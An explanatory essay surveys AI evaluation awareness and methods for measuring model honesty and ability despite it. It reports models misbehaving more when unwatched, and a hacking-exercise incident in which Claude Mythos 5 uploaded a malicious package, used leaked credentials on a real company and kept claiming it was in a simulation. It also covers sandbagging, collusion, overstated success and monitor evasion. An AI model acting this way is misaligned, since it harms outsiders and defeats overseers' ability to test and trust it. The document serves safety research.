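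In 2025, Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with such things as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less but misbehaved more, according to a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though weakening a feature may also affect a model in other ways.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that made the test obvious instead. Models were given a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53%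 with it. The work took only a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, an obvious test would have found about a fifth of the cheating.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work. The tests concerned what an agent does when it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real work, which doesn't fit the usual worry that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly.

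Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told models about the tests. Saying only that the model was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's real purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model told that a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in ordinary work. The two experiments are compatible, because peralice's line also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured.

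How often models mention tests is a poor guide to how wrong the results are. It would be more useful to report what the models thought the tests were for and how their behaviour changed when that belief changed.

### When a model mistakes the real world for a test

Evaluation awareness can also be mistaken. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

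The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It spent much of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to open the account it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that owned it.

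Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. When its actions produced results that only the real internet could explain, it praised the simulation for being elaborate. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the surrounding story, and these copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps.

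In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents it disclosed mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It believes they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from replaying the Mythos 5 session from chosen points with altered details. In replays starting just before the model committed to the upload, adding more signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its permitted area in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It gave up on uploading the package by that route only when a line stated outright that the computer it was contacting was live on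 the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The model's tendency to continue what it had started therefore seems to have mattered, as well as its stated belief about the simulation.

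The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the error, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

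Anthropic's tests before release hadn't led it to expect behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

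It has since built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same difficulty with Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this suspicion explained the attacks.

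More realistic tests can't remove this danger. A model that can't tell tests from ordinary use may mistake ordinary use for a test, and if it is careless in simulations, it may then be careless in reality. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 didn't.

### Tests made from real conversations

Tests of how models usually behave still have to look like ordinary use, which the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did not. One way to do this is to build the tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation, have a new model write the next response, and check it for misbehaviour.

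OpenAI used this method to compare Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A coding agent also has to open files and run programs, and OpenAI couldn't let a test version act on its real systems again, so another AI model imitated the computer's responses. Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

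OpenAI checked the realism by showing Sol the original and the replayed version of the same task and asking which was real. Sol picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the replays were perfect. The result would be about the same if 15% of the replays were obviously fake and the rest were perfect. This average can't show whether the recognisable tasks are the ones that matter most for safety.

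Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The last figure comes from a mixture of other models, so a fair comparison would use Astra's own real work, which OpenAI can do now that people use the model. Reassuringly, Astra's advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, and OpenAI found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring at nearly the same rate in replays as in real use.

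Some suspicion of being tested is natural even in real work. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, tool errors and files that someone has edited since the model last looked make models suspect a test in both tests and real work.

A harder problem is that ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something terrible. In 54,218 tasks, neither model did anything in OpenAI's most serious category, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be above about one in 18,000. At that rate, a model doing a million similar tasks a day would still take about 55 such actions. Rates can also be much higher in unusual situations, such as a hacking exercise that someone has connected to the internet by mistake.

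Testers can write dramatic scenarios to cover rare, dangerous situations, but these are the scenarios models are most likely to recognise as tests. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even measuring how realistic a test is requires data from real use. In the most dangerous situations, collecting that data would mean letting the model act when the danger is real, which testers are trying to avoid. Replayed conversations therefore work well for estimating common misbehaviour, but they cannot reliably rule out a rare disaster.

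Researchers can avoid the problem of making tests realistic by studying what models have already done in real use, where there is no test to recognise. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an independent research group. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, and about another 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. But this method only works after people have started using a model, when any harm has already happened.

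### Checking a secret test from outside

Outsiders can't easily check results from private conversations. The company chooses the conversations, runs the model, grades the responses and publishes the rate, much as the IRS checks its own audit formula. The secrecy is also permanent, because a company can't publish its users' conversations the way an examiner can publish old questions after replacing them.

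OpenAI has tested whether outsiders could use public conversations to estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of a chatbot. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had five OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

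The public estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. The estimates were rough, but they could still distinguish a frequent problem from a rare one because the rates ranged from very rare to fairly common. When the grader could not see the chain of thought, as would be the case for most outsiders, the average error rose only to a factor of 4.0.

The method was much less accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tool use and long tasks, such as misrepresenting whether the work is finished. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before such uses were common. It is also public, so a company could train a model on it, and the accuracy that Sheahan and Carroll found would then be no guide to later results. Newer public data would include more tool use and long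 tasks, but companies could train on it too.

Companies can also give selected outsiders access, as the IRS did with the Stanford researchers, though the value of this depends on how much access they get. Apollo had three days with a version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents. Under the agreement, METR will also get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its account of that case.

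The objection is strongest when a company withholds information that wouldn't help anyone game the test. It can publish how many cases it used, how it graded them, when it built the test and whether it trained the model on the test. OpenAI added some of this information about Astra's tests six days after first publishing the results. Without that information, readers couldn't have known which tests were new to the model.

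Publishing more about tests gives future models more to learn from. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that companies remove descriptions of specific tests and monitoring systems from their training text. People could still read about a test, but models wouldn't learn about it from training. Cam considers the idea technically feasible but wants more experiments before recommending it. Removing the descriptions would offer less protection against a model with web access, since Claude Opus 4.6 found BrowseComp's code and key by searching for them.

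## AI measurements meant to work when the model knows the method

If an AI model solves a fresh problem whose answer it hasn't seen and someone can check, it has the ability to solve it. A model that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. Similarly, a chess program can lose on purpose, but it can't keep beating grandmasters unless it plays very well.

Because a model can deliberately give wrong answers, a public test can more easily show that it can do at least a certain amount than that it can do no more. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 new questions with four options each. Nobody scores 80 by guessing, so a model with that score must know much of the material, even if it knew how the test worked. A score of 30 could come from ignorance or pretence. Only a score far below the 25 expected from guessing would reveal the pretence. Random guessing produces ten or fewer correct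 answers about once in 7,000 tests, so a model that scored ten probably knew which answers to avoid.

A company can advertise a model with only the lower bound on its ability, but it needs the upper bound to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The reassuring result in that case is failure, which a model can fake. In tests of behaviour, a model can fake good conduct. If it deletes files without permission, it has shown that it will do so, but if it leaves them alone, it may be behaving well only for the test.

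### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest lower bounds come from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and what came before, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The kernel's code is public, but knowing it doesn't help anyone prove something false. The kernel checks whether the steps lead to the conclusion, which is what mathematicians want to know. Unlike a lender's formula, it doesn't rely on proxies, such as a confident style or respectable citations. The kernel could still have a bug, but people can guard against this by checking the proof with a separately written kernel. A proof could also rest on an extra assumption, but Lean can list the assumptions a proof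 uses.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles such as colouring the dots in a network, where each rule links two dots and the colour of one determines what colour the other should be. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture roughly states that even finding a poor approximate solution to such problems can be extremely hard. For example, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture makes the same claim for every such pair of percentages, however close to 100% and 0%.

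The proof passed Lean's check before people understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, said that apparently almost none of the 372 major results in the release had yet been understood by any human. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and said it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to piece together some of the basic claims from different parts of the paper. The Lean check doesn't depend on people understanding the proof. Their understanding matters more for results without a Lean version, some of which "could have issues", according to an OpenAI warning quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

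People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. If someone had written "about half of the rules" instead of "99%", the kernel would have accepted a correct proof of a result researchers had established in 2018. If someone had fixed the number of colours at ten, the 1% claim would have been empty, because a random colouring would satisfy a tenth of the rules on average, so every puzzle would have a colouring that satisfies more than 1%. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. With the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it calculates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning.

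Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. People can also write the statement themselves before the model starts, so the model can't substitute an easier one. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people also need to check the formal statement of a later result. OpenAI says this result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. Outside experts were still examining the result in late October.

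Few other tasks have a check this complete. Programmers test software by running it on examples, but a program can pass every example and still fail on other inputs. A model that knows the examples can write a program that handles only those.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Most question-and-answer tests for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. They think this is one reason models keep confidently stating plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under the usual scoring, even a random date scores better on average than "I don't know", because it has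 a one-in-365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold:

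| Announced threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average at 60% confidence | Average at 90% confidence | Average at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.60 | +0.90 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.20 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0 | +0.50 |

This measurement works better when the model knows the method. If testers kept the penalty for wrong answers secret, a model that answered more often would score higher when the penalty was small, and one that abstained more often would score higher when it was large. The ranking would then partly depend on which model had guessed the penalty correctly. When the penalty is public, the same policy is best at every threshold. Some exams tell students the penalty for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

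Testers can also ask the same questions at several thresholds. If a model answers a question at 75% but declines at 90%, this shows roughly how confident it is. If it answers just as often at 90% as at 50%, and makes just as many mistakes, the threshold is not affecting its answers.

Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in mainstream benchmarks, not just in special tests for false statements. Otherwise, a model that learned to admit ignorance would score better on the special tests and worse on all the others. The penalties discourage bluffing but can't reveal hidden ability, because a model can still say "I don't know" when it knows the answer.

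### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, the squared error that also served to pay the weather forecaster. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q, the average reward is

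p² − (q − p)²

The model loses the second part by misreporting its confidence, and increases the first part by choosing the answer most likely to be right. So it gains nothing by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. That would score 0, while giving an answer with a 60% chance of being right and reporting 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average.

Some other proper scoring rules would fail here because, although they reward honest confidence, they would also reward deliberately wrong answers. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the honest 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give an obviously wrong answer and admit that it was wrong.

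Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They compared the result with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
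| Calibration error on the same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so an error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points. In a similar comparison on mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

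The new reward almost eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on familiar questions without making the model much less accurate. On unfamiliar questions the gap was still 21 points, which is too large to rely on the model's stated confidence. That gap was 40 points before either kind of training, and rewarding only correct answers had made it slightly worse. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. It did nearly as well, with gaps of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones, but running two models takes more computation. Later researchers have kept the new reward's approach, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a correct answer.

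### Comparing models when nobody has the answers

The methods so far need someone to know the right answer, at least afterwards. This will be harder as models take on questions that people can't answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, the method for rewarding honest restaurant reviews, to language models.

Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first on its own and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. For example, if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, it scores 1.39. If its answer lowers the estimate to 5%, it scores −0.69. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict other models' answers, while a misleading one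 should make its predictions worse.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and looked at the correct answers only to check the method. In one test, they told one copy of a model to be honest and another copy to deceive. Across 36 combinations of expert and tested model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on an average of 68% of questions, with a range of 44–81%. The average is clearly better than chance, but the method is too unreliable to judge a single answer. Averages over many questions are more useful.

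They also used the scores in training. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using these scores worked better than asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly.

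Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror, who relies more on a witness when unable to work out the truth alone. A misleading witness then does more damage and gets a lower score. By contrast, judge models that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5–20 times their size.

The method's scores tracked the models' accuracy much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where more accurate models tended to score worse. The choice of expert also affected the results. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying out experts on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs a partial answer key.

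It can also fail when many of the models deceive. In one experiment with four models, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two were deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover collusion. This is a serious gap for AI, because a company may run many copies of one model, and they could give the same misleading answer without communicating.

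### Rewarding confessions

A simpler way to find out whether a model broke the rules is to ask it. Ordinary training can discourage honest replies, because a model that admits to cheating may lose the reward it earned by cheating. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this penalty.

After the model finishes its answer, it is asked to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more reward for admitting it.

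In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, even though some were the wrong length. In its confession, it wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour, so the share of misbehaviour the model hid depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

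OpenAI says most of the missed cases came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix this, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected.

In the most encouraging experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model learned to trick the judge with its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge.

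This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a proof like the one behind the Brier score. The judge has no ground truth about what the model did, and it rewards whichever report it rates most convincing. Better models may invent convincing false reports more easily. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and it used far less training than a finished model gets.

### Bringing out hidden ability

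A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test. Rewards for honesty may not reveal this, so researchers have also looked for methods that rely less on the model's cooperation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether testers could detect sandbagging.

One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the prompt included a password. The password let the team measure the two models' real ability and prove that they were holding back. The other three models were harmless, but the team had made some of them look suspicious. A second team, without the password, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

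The testers spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three harmless ones and missing one of the sandbaggers. Then they got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

The training worked much better than this result suggests. For each test, the researchers repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution by a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers. One of them improved by 35 percentage points on the only test where it had been holding back, but the testers ran out of time to try this during the contest and found out only afterward. Training on a different task or training the model not to refuse requests didn't work reliably.

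A jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging, though, because real learning can raise it too. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the testers still suspected it. The sandbagger that gained 35 points had been hiding only about 13, judging by its performance with the password.

These false alarms matter less if the aim is to find out what a model can do. Testers can use the score after training, whatever caused it to rise, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. This method requires at least one correct solution, which may be hard to get if the model is better at the task than any person or trusted model.

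They also warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than reluctance that comes from a model's own aims. The contest had only one team of testers, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. So the experiment shows that brief training can reveal hidden ability, but not how often this would work on a model that nobody had deliberately locked.

### Reading a model's internal activity

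The testers in this contest also looked for signs of deception inside the models. They told each model to play an honest or dishonest character making statements about the world, and recorded its internal activity. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to tell the honest recordings from the dishonest ones, and applied it to the model's activity during the tests.

The probe gave high readings for one sandbagger on many tests. After the contest, researchers confirmed that these readings fell when they supplied the password, so the probe had detected something connected with the sandbagging. But the testers hadn't trusted the probe enough to act on it. Their caution was reasonable, because probes also gave false alarms on harmless models and missed the other sandbagger. The testers found that the probe for that second sandbagger was useless when they told the model to do badly on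 purpose and the reading didn't rise as it should have. Developers could use the same check before relying on any such tool.

Anthropic's researchers are working on this problem because models are revealing less in their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more of what leads to a model's decisions.

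The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool, identifies concepts that a model is using partway through its calculations. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that uses the yen may represent "Japan" internally but write only "Tokyo". The lens looks for such concepts by measuring how small changes in activity at one stage affect later stages, averaged over many texts. Some of these measurements are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version found the model's intermediate concepts more reliably.

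Finding "Japan" is easier to verify than finding an intention to deceive, because researchers know which country the model needs in order to answer. Anthropic already uses monitors that read a model's internal activity, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

These monitors, like the chain of thought, give better evidence if the company doesn't use them in training, because a model could otherwise learn to misbehave without setting off the alarm.

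### When a model's aims differ from its reward

The weather forecaster reports honestly because the employer pays in money, which the employer knows the forecaster wants. Training changes an AI model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, but nobody knows whether the model wants the reward. A model that reported honestly throughout training might have done so because it values accuracy, wants approval, or has some other aim that honesty happened to help. Models with these different motives would look the same in training but might behave differently later.

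The forecaster's employer could counter the umbrella company's bribe by raising the penalty for errors. But an AI developer can't calculate how large the penalty needs to be, because it doesn't know how strong the model's other aims are or whether the model cares about the penalty at all.

This objection undermines any claim that a public scoring rule makes honesty the best choice for every model. Kalai and colleagues' thresholds give a model a reason to admit ignorance only if it wants points. Qiu and colleagues say their guarantee applies to models that were trained on the peer prediction score or that try to maximise it. In their experiments, the scores usually favoured honest answers from other models too, but in most of them the deceptive models were following instructions, not pursuing their own aims or trying to beat the scoring method. Confessions are also vulnerable, because a model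 with a strong reason to hide something might make the extra effort to invent a convincing story.

One reply is that consistently rewarding honest reports in training should make them more common whatever the model's aims, even if reward is not among them. Damani and colleagues' results support this, though the improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. Developers have good reason to stop rewarding bluffs even if they can't guarantee honesty. But training could also produce a model that is honest only when its answers seem checkable, and evaluation awareness would make such a model hard to catch.

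The objection doesn't affect measurements of what a model has already done. If a model reported 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and got about 900 right, its confidence was accurate on those questions, whatever its motives. But accurate confidence doesn't show that the model tried its best, because a model can also look perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them.

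The objection doesn't apply to Lean proofs either. A model could deceive mathematicians with a misleading formal statement, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false one. For the same reason, success on any new task with a reliable check is still evidence of ability.

Neither training a model on correct solutions nor reading its internal activity requires the model to want a reward, but both depend on assumptions that researchers have tested in only a few models, most of which they had altered or instructed themselves. The first method assumes that training can overcome whatever makes the model hold back, and the second assumes that an internal sign of deception means the same thing in a model that deceives for its own reasons as in one told to deceive.

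A developer who needs an upper bound on a model's ability can train it on correct solutions, measure it again, and allow a margin for any ability the training failed to bring out. Researchers don't yet know how large that margin should be.
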